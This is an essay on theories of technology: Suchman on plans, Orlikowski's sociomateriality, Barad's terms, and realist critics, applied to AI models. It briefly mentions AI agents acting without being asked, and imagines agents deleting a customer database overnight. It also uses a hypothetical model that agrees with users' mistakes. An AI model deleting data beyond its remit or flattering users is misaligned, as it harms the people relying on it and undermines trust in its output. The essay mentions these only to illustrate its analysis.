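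Suchman describes the machine's insensitivity to circumstances as both a resource for design and a fundamental limitation. The designers could build the help system only because it ignored almost everything and matched a few signals to a plan, so its insensitivity was not simply the result of carelessness.

### What a plan does

The design was based on a theory from cognitive science that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out, so that understanding someone means recognising their plan. Suchman contrasts two navigators whom anthropologists had described. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, has a destination but no course, and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his route.

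Suchman argues that all action is like the Trukese navigator's, however carefully somebody has planned it. The European also has to respond to the wind. She describes plans as resources for action and compares them to maps, which help travellers but do not control their movements. For example, a nurse may plan to see her patients in the order of their beds. If the patient in bed two is at X-ray, the plan does not cover this, but it does help her notice whom she still has to see. Afterwards she may well report that she did her round in order, because people tidy up their actions when they describe them.

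Suchman is a firmer realist here than Latour. She writes that she and the cognitive scientists are both trying to describe human action faithfully, and that it has a reality beyond both their models and her own accounts. This allows her to say that the planning theory is wrong about people. Her films support the middle claim without requiring the strong one, since nobody could have found the misunderstandings by examining only the program or only the users.

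Suchman's *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) reissued her earlier study with new chapters that drew on actor-network theory and on feminist scholars such as Donna Haraway. Suchman took from Haraway the idea that people build cultural images into material things. For instance, designers who picture a good assistant as a discreet servant may make software that hides the human labour behind it. She now treated agency as arising from how people and machines are joined, so how much of it the machine has is a poor question. But she did not treat people and machines as fully symmetrical. She argued that they shape each other in different ways, and that it is people who put these arrangements together.

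### "AI" as one thing

Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks why people who disagree about nearly everything else to do with AI agree that it is a thing. Someone who says AI will cure cancer and someone who says it will destroy jobs are both treating many techniques, products and companies as a single agent. Suchman defines "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, praised this definition and quoted her remark that the term has a "strategic vagueness". The vagueness serves AI's promoters because journalists, policymakers and the public assume that somebody else knows what the term refers to.

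Critics who attack AI's power without asking what the word "AI" covers can unintentionally reinforce the idea that it is one powerful thing, which may be what people raising money for it want investors to think. Suchman accepts that the techniques exist and are spreading, but she wants critics to be specific about them. For example, instead of saying that AI is taking clerks' jobs, a critic might say that a certain insurer bought transcription software and then cut forty posts, which readers could check.

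The many definitions that Sun and colleagues collected suggest that she is right about the vagueness, although they cannot show that anyone benefits from it or intends it. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) similarly treats AI as a political concept and examines what influential technology commentators say about it in public. Sometimes, though, people are right to speak of a single thing. One language model can draft letters, write code and describe photographs with the same weights, so a regulator who makes rules for that model knows what the rules apply to. Problems arise when people treat a finding about one model as a finding about "AI" in general.

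### Which parts need a limited machine

Some of Suchman's case depended on the copier being very limited by today's standards. With a camera, a microphone and a current model, a copier could detect that the original was a book, pick up the users' argument about an instruction, and ask them what they were trying to do. The limits on what Suchman's copier could detect were therefore mostly those of its time, though a model still receives only what its sensors and software pass on. AI Now Institute's *What is AI*, a recorded conversation with Suchman, contrasts closed-world data, in which AI is relatively good at finding patterns, with open settings, which people often have to rearrange before machines work well in them. The size of that gap will differ from one model to the next, so an argument that rests on it needs regular checking.

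Suchman's objection to scripts also applies much less to language models. She called it intractable to settle in advance what an instruction will mean in every situation where someone follows it. The copier's designers had tried to do that, but developers of language models mostly don't, because the model generates a new answer to each request and takes the conversation so far into account. This partly vindicates her, since engineers made progress by giving up the approach she said would fail. It also means her study gives no reason to think machines can't hold a useful conversation.

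Suchman did not claim to have shown that. In the thesis she raised the old puzzle of whether a machine is intelligent if its behaviour is indistinguishable from an intelligent person's. Anyone who answers that the inner process must match too needs a way to compare processes without falling back on comparing behaviour. She thought the puzzle somewhat moot, because engineers were struggling to build a device that even appeared to act with purpose. They can now build such devices, so the puzzle matters again. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) places the book among the principled challenges to "strong" AI, whose critics doubt that people and machines can be reduced to one another. There may be good arguments for that doubt, but films of people failing to work a copier in the 1980s are not strong evidence for it.

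Suchman's claim about plans applies to capable machines too. A software agent may write out ten steps for fixing a bug, but if a test fails at step three, it has to do something the list did not specify. The agent uses the list as a resource, much as the nurse uses the order of beds. A more capable model would not remove the need to look at the arrangement, since somebody on the ward must still have the authority to act on its warnings.

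Suchman's later view of agency is harder to assess. It fits the copier well, which did nothing until somebody pressed a button. It fits less easily with AI agents that in 2026 did things nobody had asked them to do, although people had still supplied the agents' tools and access.

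## Sociomateriality: technology as performed in practice

Suchman's later work helped persuade Wanda Orlikowski, a management scholar at MIT, of the strong claim that people and technologies have no fixed properties apart from their relations in practice. Orlikowski had begun with a more modest view. She grew up in South Africa under apartheid and designed databases before she discovered sociology. *An Interview with Wanda Orlikowski* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Orlikowski, 2025) discusses how she came to see apartheid as a structure that existed only because everybody enacted it every day. She found a theory of such structures in the work of the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who held that social structures, such as an office's rules about who may interrupt whom, last only as long as people keep acting on them. Orlikowski first made a similar argument about software.

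### One program, several technologies-in-practice

In the 1990s she studied Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents within an organisation. At a large consulting firm, the IT department installed thousands of copies and expected great changes, but the consultants hardly used it. At a company she called Zeta, the customer support staff took it up eagerly. She followed them for two years and saw many small changes in how they worked. For example, they recorded customers' problems in a shared database, and in time began to look through one another's open cases and offer help.

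Orlikowski compared these groups in a 2000 paper, *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*. She called a pattern of use that people keep reproducing a *technology-in-practice*, and said that one program can give rise to several. The consultants had reasons to ignore Notes. They had to bill their hours to clients and competed with one another for promotion, so learning the program took time away from billable work, and sharing expertise could help their rivals. The firm's own technical staff, who faced less of this pressure, used Notes to solve problems together.

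Earlier writers, including Orlikowski, held that designers build structures into a technology and that users then adopt or resist those structures. She later argued that the structures emerge only in use. For example, a box marked "priority" on a form does not put calls in order until staff start taking them by priority.

This way of studying technology is called the *practice lens*. The comparison is good evidence for the weak claim, especially the difference within the consulting firm, where both groups had the same program and employer. The comparison is weaker evidence about which features of the groups mattered, since consultants and technicians differed in pay, training and type of work. It does not support the strong claim, because it is interesting only if the program at Zeta and the program at the consulting firm were the same thing.

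### Search results and BlackBerrys

In the early 2000s, Orlikowski found that these ideas did not work well enough for studying virtual worlds. She turned to Suchman, to the anthropologist Annemarie Mol and to the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, and dropped the idea that people and materials are separate things that interact.

In the 2007 essay that set out "constitutive entanglement", Orlikowski rejects two habits of earlier research. Some scholars treated technology as an outside force that works the same way everywhere. Others wrote so much about the meanings people give to technology that they left out the technology itself. She also rejects the obvious alternative, that people and technologies shape each other, because two things can do that only if they were separate to begin with. She sees the distinction between people and technology as one that analysts make.

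One of her examples is a researcher searching with Google. The company's PageRank algorithm scores a web page by the links to it from other pages, and links from highly ranked pages count for more. A page's rank therefore depends on other pages, and it changes as people around the world add and remove links. The same search gives different results next month, and may also do so in another country. In 2006 Google opened a censored service in China, where a search for the banned Falun Gong movement produced only articles denouncing it.

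Orlikowski concludes that Google's search results depend neither on the social and the material separately nor on an interaction between them. The results don't depend on the two separately, since nobody could predict them from Google's code without the links. But it doesn't follow that there is no interaction. PageRank is a rule for turning links into scores, and the rule can stay the same on a day when a million links change, which engineers rely on when they run it again.

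The other example comes from a private equity firm that she and her colleagues called Plymouth. In 2000 the firm gave BlackBerrys, early handheld email devices, to 27 of its staff. The devices received messages automatically at all hours. No rule required staff to reply quickly, but they soon expected one another to, and one partner said that people wondered what was wrong with him if he had not answered within an hour. A colleague checked his own device in bed at three or four in the morning. The firm prided itself on its respect for family life, and these habits were beginning to undermine it.

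Orlikowski argues that the automatic delivery of email mattered only because people kept the devices switched on, carried them everywhere and kept looking at them. They did so because messages kept arriving. She writes that this is "not a matter of the technology interacting with the social", yet her evidence reads much like an account of interaction. A partner sends a message late at night, an associate answers it, and the partner learns that late messages get answers and sends more. As with the clinics' nurses and their alerts, we can follow this loop only by keeping its parts distinct. The interviews show convincingly that the loop existed, but they would look the same whether or not people and devices were separate before it began.

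### What it means to call them inseparable

Orlikowski and Scott developed the argument a year later for management scholars, who had mostly ignored technology. They reviewed 2,027 articles published in four leading journals over ten years and found that only 100 dealt with it directly. They divided existing research into two streams. In one, scholars treat technology as a distinct thing with effects, asking, for example, whether spending on computers raises productivity. In the other, people and technologies depend on each other and change together over time. Trist's coal-mining research fits best in this stream. They called a third stream sociomateriality, in which people and things have no inherent properties and acquire their form and capabilities only through one another.

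They quote Latour, who says it is absurd to explain a battle by imagining naked soldiers on one side and a heap of tanks, uniforms and paperwork on the other, and then asking how the two are related. Latour is right that no battle ever began like that. But quartermasters still count soldiers and boots separately, and without those separate counts nobody could say that an army is 5,000 pairs of boots short.

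*Enacting Accountability in IS Research after the Sociomaterial Turn(ing)* (Schultze, van den Heuvel and Niemimaa, 2020), an editorial for information systems researchers, takes a simpler example from the psychologist Brent Slife. Somebody who is dying of cold finds a store of wooden tennis rackets. On what Slife calls the weak relational view, these are rackets that happen to be useful as fuel. On the strong view they are firewood, and only a person who abstracts from the deadly situation could call them sports equipment. The strong view is persuasive about what the objects are *for*, but the rackets burn because they are made of wood, and aluminium ones would not. A defender could answer that "wood" is also a category that people made for their purposes. That is true of the word, but whether the material burns does not depend on how people categorise it.

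It is not entirely clear how literally Orlikowski and Scott mean the claim. They describe sociomateriality as part of a "palette of approaches" and accept that older approaches will suit some studies. If things had no inherent properties, those older approaches would start from a falsehood, and it would be odd to recommend them for anything. Schultze and colleagues avoid this difficulty by calling sociomateriality a philosophical stance, a way of seeing that people justify by its usefulness. We can then judge it by whether researchers who adopt it notice more, which is an easier question than whether things have inherent properties.

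### Barad's three terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from Karen Barad, who started from an experiment in quantum physics. Light that passes through two slits makes a striped pattern on a screen, as waves would. If the equipment also records which slit each particle of light went through, the stripes disappear. The physicist Niels Bohr concluded that it makes no sense to describe the light apart from the equipment. Barad extended this conclusion to the world in general.

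Barad coined *intra-action* as a contrast to "interaction", in which things exist before they affect each other, as two billiard balls do before they collide. Things that intra-act become distinct only through their relation. An *apparatus* is everything that makes it possible to observe something as a thing of a certain kind, including more than the measuring instrument. For a hospital's count of deteriorating patients, the apparatus includes the monitors, the definition of "deteriorating", the forms and the staff who fill them in. A *cut* is the boundary that the apparatus draws between what people observe and what they observe it with.

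Bohr illustrated the cut between observer and object with a person holding a stick in a dark room. If she grips it firmly, she can use it to feel the furniture, and the stick works as part of her. If she holds it loosely, she feels the stick itself, which becomes the object. Neither boundary is the true one, but she can't use both at once. People who test chatbots face a similar choice between testing the model's weights alone and testing the whole product, including its filters and standing instructions. A product can refuse a dangerous request that its model would have answered, so a report that "the chatbot is safe" means little unless we know which one they tested.

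Barad adds that researchers are responsible for their cuts, even though equipment and the habits of their discipline shape much of the choice. This is good advice for anyone who publishes a test result. Barad's argument from physics is weaker. Barad intends it as more than an analogy, but quantum effects are negligible at the scale of hotels and hospital wards, and the fact that light has no definite path before somebody measures it is no reason to think that people are indefinite until somebody studies them. The idea of a cut doesn't depend on the physics. A more cautious writer could say that the world has many real boundaries and that researchers pick the ones that suit their purpose.

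### A formula that made itself true, for a while

Sociomaterial scholars also rely on the idea of *performativity*. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that saying some sentences performs an action. A couple who say "I do" at their wedding are getting married, not describing a marriage. Callon later extended the idea to economics, where a theory is performative if it helps bring about the reality it describes.

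The best-known case is the formula for pricing options that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, on or before a certain date. The formula calculates what an option should cost from the current share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's *volatility*, which measures how much its price fluctuates. Future volatility is unknown, but a trader can work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility that would produce that price in the formula. If the formula is correct, options on the same share that expire on the same day should all yield the same volatility, whatever their fixed prices, because volatility is a property of the share.

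When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices fitted the formula badly. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders took onto the trading floor. If the sheet gave $5 for an option that was selling at $6, a trader could sell it and hold some of the shares to offset the risk. As more traders did this, the price would fall towards $5. By the mid-1980s, prices fitted the formula closely. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied this history partly with Yuval Millo, concluded that the formula had helped to create the prices it described. Orlikowski and Scott use this part of the story as an example of performativity.

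Since the crash of October 1987, options that pay out in a crash have tended to cost more than the formula implies, and the backwards calculation has given different volatilities for different fixed prices. MacKenzie thought the use of option theory may have contributed to this. Funds had been protecting themselves with a technique derived from the theory, which required them to sell as prices fell, and their selling probably made the fall worse. He used the term *counterperformativity* for cases where using a model makes the world less like the model.

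MacKenzie and Millo gave two reasons for the formula's early success: traders used it to exploit wrong prices, and markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. Only the first is a clear case of traders' use of a formula making it true. Cheaper trading, for instance, would have improved the fit even if traders had never used the formula. The two are hard to separate, though, because the theory also helped the market grow by making options respectable. In either case, traders kept using the formula after 1987 and prices still deviated from it, which is evidence against a careless version of performativity in which people can make any description true by acting on it.

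*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) applies the idea to a prosecutor's office that ranks its cases with a machine learning score. The score influences which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses, so it changes the cases it is supposed to describe. For example, two equally strong cases might score 70 and 40. Prosecutors would interview the witnesses in the first case at once, and by the time they got to the second, its witnesses might have moved away. If the first case then ended in a conviction and the second collapsed, the score would look accurate. If the office had sent its best investigators to the low-scoring cases, the same score might have looked useless.

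The formula for the clinics' catch rate can accommodate this. It was *c*(*w*, *D*), where *w* is the model's weights and *D* is the records. Performativity means that the records depend on the model and on the policy *p* that people follow in using it, so the rate becomes *c*(*w*, *D*(*w*, *p*)). The accuracy of a score in use therefore depends partly on policy, which is a strong argument for the middle claim. The paper contends that standard thinking about machine learning can't reveal a model's participation in what it describes. That seems too pessimistic, because the office could hide the scores from its prosecutors in a random tenth of cases and compare the results.

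### Two ways of rating a hotel

Orlikowski and Scott use Barad's terms in a 2014 study of hotels, *What Happens When Evaluation Goes Online?* It compares inspectors from the AA, a British motoring organisation, with reviewers on the website TripAdvisor. Schultze and colleagues cite it as an example of how to contrast what two apparatuses bring about.

An AA inspector books a room like any other guest, stays the night and checks the hotel against published standards. In the morning, the inspector tells the manager who he is and discusses the findings. The AA gives the hotel one to five stars. On TripAdvisor, anybody can post a review under an invented name, and an algorithm that the company does not fully disclose uses the reviews to rank a town's hotels.

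The AA's scheme and the ranking produce different kinds of quality. Under the AA's scheme, a manager can read the standards and prepare for them, and every hotel in a town could have four stars. In a ranking only one hotel can come first, so a hotel may drop a place because its neighbour hired a better cook. An AA inspector stays anonymous for a night, then talks to the manager and can explain the verdict. A reviewer may stay anonymous for ever, so a manager who reads about a rude receptionist may not know which guest complained, or even whether the complainant stayed there. Hotel managers checked the site often, replied in public and changed things to suit guests they could not identify.

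Orlikowski and Scott interpret each apparatus as helping to produce the hotel's value instead of reporting a value that was already there. This is surely correct for "four-star" and "third-best in Brighton", since neither exists without a rating scheme. It works less well for damp or bedbugs, which a hotel has before anybody rates it and which both schemes might detect. A study like this also can't show how much of a manager's behaviour each scheme caused, because many hotels had to deal with both. Even so, an observer who assumed that the two schemes measured the same thing, one well and the other badly, would have missed most of what changed.

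### Two statements about AI

In 2025 Scott and Orlikowski applied their approach to AI in *Exploring AI-in-the-making*. The book chapter *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes this work as a study of how AI technologies and social practices develop through their ongoing relations. The subtitle of *Exploring AI-in-the-making* refers to "genealogies" of AI's performativity. The philosopher Michel Foucault took the term from Friedrich Nietzsche and used it for a history of something that now seems natural, told without assuming that events were always leading to it.

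A genealogy of the hospital's alert, for example, would trace how "deterioration" became something a program could score. Someone chose which readings to include, and someone else decided which past patients counted as cases. The hospital already had machines that recorded pulse every few minutes, but none that recorded whether a patient seemed frightened. Such a history can show a hospital that its tool could have been built differently, which is useful to know before it signs another contract. It does not show that the tool lacks fixed properties now. British engineers could have chosen a different railway gauge in the nineteenth century, but a train built to another gauge still can't run on their tracks.

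In *Artificial Intelligence as an Organizing Capability Arising from Human‐Algorithm Relations*, also published in 2025, management scholars Stelmaszak, Joshi and Constantiou make the bolder proposal that AI is an organisation's capability to analyse, learn and act, and that it arises from relations between people and algorithms. They reject the view that AI resides in algorithms, which they call the entity view. They draw on *posthumanism*, a family of theories that do not treat the human being as the natural centre of action, and they call their proposal an ontological shift, meaning a change in how we understand what AI is and not only in how to manage it.

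They give this capability three properties, which they illustrate in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the Journal of Management Studies' website. *Connectivity* means there is no AI until people and algorithms connect. They say Uber's matching algorithm decides nothing until riders request trips and drivers accept them. *Codependence* means people and algorithms need each other, since algorithms can't set goals or interpret context without human input and people can't match the speed and scale of algorithms. *Emergence* means the capability changes as people and algorithms change. For example, radiologists get better at questioning an algorithm's outputs, and the algorithm improves through the images they label.

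It follows that managers cannot simply buy AI and roll it out. Stelmaszak and colleagues give the example of the drug company Novo Nordisk, which introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant to its staff on a large scale. The company had to set up networks of enthusiasts, adapt its training to different jobs and support people when their initial excitement turned to frustration. They also cite a report that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI produced no measurable return, and they blame the entity view for leading managers to expect results as soon as AI is installed. That explanation may be right, but the figure only measures how many projects disappointed. Testing the explanation would require comparing managers who hold the entity view with managers who don't. A manager could also think of AI as a product and still budget generously for training, as people do with aircraft.

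The radiology example is hard to reconcile with the ontological shift, because it describes radiologists and an algorithm that each change in response to the other, which is the two-way shaping that Orlikowski rejected in 2007. Some of the disagreement with the entity view is also about what "AI" means. In the terms used here, Stelmaszak and colleagues reserve the word for something the arrangement can do, while most people use it for the model or the AI system. We could adopt their usage, but the model's weights would still be in a file on a server, and a hospital would still want to know what that file contains.

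Connectivity is harder to apply to newer systems. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that much sociomaterial research is about technologies that mediate between people and their work, whereas AI agents now coordinate with one another before anything they produce reaches a person. One agent's plan can become the others' task list, and a system can come to treat a note in its memory as true. Suppose that five agents working on a company's software overnight delete a customer database. If AI exists only where people and algorithms connect, it is unclear whether any AI was there at the time. Stelmaszak and colleagues could reasonably answer that people set the goal the evening before and will live with the result, but this broadens "connect" so much that almost any program anyone has ever started would qualify.

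### What a researcher would do differently

A researcher who accepts only the weak claim would treat the hospital's alert as a tool that stays the same from ward to ward. She would record staffing, training and the number of false alarms on each ward, and report how the tool's effects vary with them.

The researcher who accepts the strong claim would begin with a practice, such as the night round, and ask how "the tool", "the nurse" and "a patient at risk" become separate things during it. Schultze and colleagues collect examples of this approach. Marko Niemimaa, who co-wrote the editorial, watched technicians run a power grid and kept reminding himself to look for action spread across people, screens and headsets. Another researcher studied fitness trackers by wearing one and recording her own reactions, and a third team studied how Moroccan officials create and maintain the boundaries of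 government organisations. These researchers are also expected to explain their own part in the result, including why they drew their boundaries where they did.

Some of these practices would improve anybody's research. The first researcher assumes that every ward has the same tool. The second would ask what keeps it the same, and might discover that one ward has an older version or that a night manager has quietly raised the threshold. But the first researcher can learn to ask that too while still believing that there is a tool. Other practices are more doubtful. In a study of the Swedish Migration Board's reception area, one researcher looked at photographs of how it used to be and imagined herself there to complete her data. Readers can't check what she imagined, and people who had once queued there could perhaps have told her more.

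The two researchers also differ in how they can advise the hospital. It might ask what would happen if it kept its staff but bought a different alert. The first researcher can try to answer, since she has treated staff and alert as separable. Her answer may be wrong, because the staff might change with the tool. The second researcher can warn the hospital about that, but to make her own prediction she has to speak of the staff and the new alert as two things, at least while making it. In the interview with Shove and colleagues, Orlikowski admits that she still struggles with the word "user" and that her field has no effective language for entanglement. Realist critics think the problem is not only one of language.

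## Realist critics: keeping people and artefacts distinct

Alistair Mutch, of Nottingham Business School, thinks the theory itself is at fault. He argues in *Sociomateriality - taking the wrong turning?* (2013) that if people and technology are inseparable, researchers cannot tell which feature of a program, or of the organisation around it, had an effect. The sociologist Mark Carrigan, who shares Mutch's realism, welcomed the paper. In *theorising socio-materiality* (2016), he quotes its charge that the approach neglects "the specificity of the systems involved" and deals poorly with the wider setting of people's work. Mutch calls this neglect perverse because Orlikowski and Scott had promised to bring material things back to the centre.

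Plymouth, the private equity firm whose staff kept checking their BlackBerrys, illustrates his point. The device delivered email automatically, fitted in a pocket and had a keyboard for short replies. The firm presumably also had junior staff who wanted to impress the partners. Any of these might have started the habit of answering email at midnight. A researcher could look for a similar firm whose devices fetched email only on request, and check whether its staff answered less email at night. But this comparison assumes that the device can change while the firm stays the same, and a researcher who takes inseparability literally has no reason to think that possible.

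Orlikowski did single out automatic delivery, so "neglect" is too strong a word for this study, but she did not weigh automatic delivery against the other candidates. *Questioning the ontology of sociomateriality* (Tunçalp, 2016) reinterprets her examples from a realist position and asks when one successful technology can replace another. BlackBerrys have since almost disappeared, but many offices still expect quick replies, which suggests that the habit and the device were at least partly separable.

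### Analytical dualism

Mutch's alternative comes from *critical realism*, a philosophy that Roy Bhaskar began in the 1970s. According to Schultze and colleagues, its central tenet is that a reality independent of people causes the events they observe. Nobody can observe that reality directly, so researchers have to infer it through theories.

The sociologist Margaret Archer added a method called *analytical dualism*. She argued that researchers should treat social structures and people's actions as distinct in their analysis, because a structure exists before the actions that change it, and the changed structure comes after them.

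Archer illustrated this with Cuba's literacy campaign. In a simplified version, everyone who can read teaches one other person each year, so the number of readers doubles annually. Everyone can read after two years if a quarter of the population could at the start, but only after four years if a sixteenth could. The teachers may work equally hard in both cases, but the second group needs two more years because of the literacy rate it inherited from people who may be dead. The rate is also an emergent property, because it belongs to the population and not to any individual.

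Archer described social change as a repeating cycle, which she called *morphogenesis*. Existing conditions shape what people can do, people act, and their actions leave new conditions for the next round. Suppose a hospital sets its alert threshold in January. A night team that starts in March gets too many false alarms and complains, and in May the hospital raises the threshold. The January threshold helps to explain the complaints, which in turn help to explain the change in May.

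Mutch (2005), in *Concerns with mutual constitution*, had already recommended this method to people who study technology. He thought Giddens and Latour conflated people, structures and technology, and that Archer's attention to time helped researchers understand context better. But her argument from time only separates what came earlier from what came later. Knowing the date of January's threshold doesn't tell us whether it was social or material. Mutch also wants researchers to distinguish the social from the material, which requires a further argument about how people differ from things.

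Analytical dualism is compatible with people and structures being unable to exist without each other. This makes it closer to Orlikowski's view than the dispute suggests, since she also accepts that analysts distinguish people from technology. Archer and Orlikowski disagree about the basis for such distinctions. Archer bases hers on an order of events that she thinks analysts discover, while Orlikowski holds that analysts make the distinction themselves.

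Carrigan adds that everything changes at once in some periods and little changes in others, and that one party sometimes has far more influence than the other. A theory in which everything always constitutes everything else has no obvious way to distinguish these cases. Archer's method has its own limits when feedback is fast. At Plymouth, messages and replies followed each other within minutes, and a researcher could hardly put them in order from interviews alone. Language models are easier to study in this respect, because developers generally keep a model's weights fixed between releases, so there is a clear before and after.

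### Roof tiles

Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organisations, uses the term *imbrication* to describe how human and material agencies interlock over time while each stays distinct. They differ in that only people act with intentions. He took the term from ancient Greek and Roman roofs, which builders often covered with overlapping flat tiles (*tegulae*) and curved tiles (*imbrices*) that together kept the rain out.

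*Sociomateriality as a Lens for Design* (Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma, 2012) contrasts this view with entanglement. It treats people and artefacts as distinct things that can be separated, though with difficulty, whereas Orlikowski holds that they were never separate to begin with.

Leonardi developed the idea by studying engineers who simulated car crashes on computers. They tended to change the software when they felt it was stopping them from reaching a goal, and to change their routines when they saw that it would let them do something new. Each change became part of what they had to work with next. This is a testable prediction, but it assumes that people can change the software. A nurse who finds an alert obstructive usually can't, so she may change her routine instead, for example by silencing the alert.

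Bratteteig and Verne studied Norwegians who phoned the tax authority for help with its online tax estimates. They warned that people who see such a system as inseparable may give up, but some of the staff who took the calls could see which parts could be separated. Commenting on the study, Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma concluded that designers need the concept of imbrication, which treats the parts as distinct but overlapping, like tiles, because nobody can rearrange a system that has no separate parts. They added that older arrangements are harder to change because later ones rest on them.

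This is a weak objection to the truth of entanglement, because a view can be discouraging and correct. Inseparable things can also be improved, as when a cook who can't take the salt out of a soup adds potatoes. Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma have a better argument in the work of Peter Galison, a historian of twentieth-century physics. He found that theories, experiments and instruments were partly autonomous, and he did not expect abrupt changes in all three to coincide. A laboratory might keep its detectors through a revolution in theory. Similarly, a hospital can replace a model and find the old habits still there the next day. Anyone who thinks people and artefacts are inseparable has to explain why one can change while the other stays as it was.

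These realist critics think entanglement describes smooth use well, when people stop noticing the tool, but loses its value when the tool breaks and people have to look at it. They also agree with Barad that language does not mirror the world, and that no description of a thing is the only true one.

### What an artefact offers, and what it is

Critics who want to keep people and things distinct still need to explain how much depends on the relation between them. Many use the idea of an *affordance*, a possibility for action that an artefact offers to a particular user. A staircase affords climbing to most adults but not to a baby. The stairs are the same for both, but the affordance also depends on the climber's legs.

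Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma use the example of a key that opens one particular door. The key can no longer open anything if somebody removes the door, and it would be useless among people who had never heard of keys. The power to open the door therefore belongs to the relation between the key, the door and the people who use them, but the key keeps its shape even when nobody is using it. They borrow the name "vehicle fallacy" for the mistake of confusing a power with the thing that carries it. One of their examples is the Vietnam War, in which the United States had military superiority but not the power that was supposed to come with it.

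The example of the key shows how someone can accept the middle claim and reject the strong one. A model's weights could be as fixed as the key's shape, while its safety, like the key's power, depended on what it encountered. Most of these realists should therefore have no objection to the hospital board's wish to examine the wards as well as the model.

Jarzabkowski and Pinch (2013), in *Sociomateriality is ‘the New Black’*, criticise research that relies on affordances. They prefer to study what people do with objects, including how they repurpose and repair them. A list of a tool's affordances drawn up in advance is likely to miss some of this. Ward staff might, for example, start using the alert screen to decide who gets the bed nearest the desk. A researcher can add that affordance to her list afterwards, but she is then describing a use she did not predict.

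Realists also have to say what makes an artefact the thing it is. Clive Lawson's *An Ontology of Technology* starts from the observation that artefacts are both material and irreducibly social. In a 2009 paper on how users find new functions for things, Philip Faulkner and Jochen Runde argued more specifically that a technological object gets its identity from its form together with the function that a community assigns to it. One of their examples was the record turntable, which hip-hop DJs turned into a musical instrument. Its form hardly changed, but its function among DJs did, so it became a different technological object.

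On this account, Slife's tennis rackets change function when somebody needs them as fuel, but they keep their form. Orlikowski can therefore be right about their function but wrong about their form.

Faulkner and Runde have also examined the foundations of sociomateriality. They find most of what its supporters say about relations uncontroversial, but think the claim that things interpenetrate probably holds only in some cases. "Landlord" and "tenant" may be such a case, since nobody can be a landlord without a tenant or a tenant without a landlord, though both people and the house existed before the lease. Faulkner and Runde accept some of Barad's idea of cuts, but argue that objects depend only to a limited extent on the practices through which people observe them.

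### Orlikowski and Scott's reply

Orlikowski and Scott answered Mutch in the same journal in 2013. They defended their field's tradition of theoretical plurality and warned that ruling out new perspectives would harm any field. They objected to his "critique by proxy" and "exclusionary discourse", and wanted to look for common ground among theories that explore "subtle realism".

The appeal to plurality is a fair answer to anybody who wants sociomaterial research to stop, but it doesn't answer the argument that the approach can't separate causes. Researchers can welcome several approaches and still ask whether a particular one can do this.

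"Critique by proxy" seems to mean attacking an approach through stand-ins, such as other people's studies. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of neglect, because a careless study doesn't discredit the theory its author cites. It is a weaker reply to the argument about causes, because inseparability is Orlikowski and Scott's own central claim.

"Subtle realism" usually means that the world exists independently of us, but we can know it only from some point of view. Mutch could accept this, and if Orlikowski and Scott mean no more than this by sociomateriality, the two sides are close. But subtle realism is hard to reconcile with Orlikowski and Scott's statement that people and things have no inherent properties, so they would have to weaken one of the two claims.

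Mutch charged Scott and Orlikowski with neglecting particular systems, and their later research answers him better than their reply did. *Entanglements in Practice* compares how the AA's hotel scheme and TripAdvisor each produce anonymity, so it clearly doesn't ignore the particular systems. But because it compares two whole practices, it can't show whether TripAdvisor's invented user names or its large number of reviewers made the difference. Mutch's complaint about specificity therefore looks overstated, but his complaint that their approach can't separate causes still stands.

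### The same weights in many places

AI sharpens the dispute because developers can copy a model exactly. Suppose a company trains a language model that tends to agree with users when they are wrong, and a hospital, a school and a law firm each use an identical copy. All three find that the model goes along with their mistakes, although they have no staff, rules or customs in common.

A realist would say that the tendency is a property of the artefact. This explains why the same fault appeared in three unrelated places, and it predicts that a fourth customer will probably meet it too. It also suggests that retraining the model once would help all of them. The tendency need not show itself everywhere, just as glass is fragile even when nobody drops it. The school, for example, might suppress the fault by instructing the model to correct its pupils. The realist's answer leaves out how often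 the fault appears in each place, where it came from, and why the file is still the same a year later.

A sociomaterialist can answer that people keep a model the same. Engineers number the versions, check copies against the original, keep old versions running and repeat tests after every change. When they stop, the model can change. A provider might put a newer model behind the old name, or compress the weights to make them cheaper to run, and customers would find that the assistant behaved differently. Realists often take this work for granted, and a buyer who does so may rely on test results for a model that the provider no longer runs.

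This explains why the tendency persists but not why the model has that particular tendency. If the company had a model that contradicted its users, its engineers could preserve that trait just as faithfully. Models do differ in such traits when researchers test them under the same conditions.

The disagreement can be put more exactly. Let *B* be the event that the model agrees with a mistake, *w* its weights, *x* everything it receives and the settings it runs with, and *m* the work of maintaining it. Maintenance affects behaviour because it helps to determine *w* and *x*. Once those are fixed, the realist expects that

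P(*B* | *w*, *x*, *m*) = P(*B* | *w*, *x*)

On the realist view, if we know which file ran, how, and on what input, knowing who looked after it doesn't help us predict the result. Two companies could test this by hosting the same file with the same settings and giving it the same thousand questions. Their rates of agreement should match, apart from chance. One company could then change the file but keep the same staff, servers and procedures. If the rates matched in the first test and the rate changed with the file in the second, the tendency would have varied with the weights and not with the host. A persistent difference between the hosts that nobody could trace to the file, the settings or the input would count against the realist.

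A sociomaterialist could object that somebody has to decide what belongs in *w* and what belongs in *x*. For instance, the company's standing instructions to the model could count as part of the product or part of the setting. That is true, and a good reason to report exactly what was copied. But in the example the company copied only the weights, and the copy had the same fault.

Weights are an unusual kind of "material" because the same weights can be in Dublin and Singapore at once. In their later work on digital objects, Faulkner and Runde treat a string of bits as a non-material object that always needs a material carrier, such as a disk. Different disks can carry the same string. On this account, a realist can say that the three customers share the same weights without treating those weights as a physical object like a hinge.

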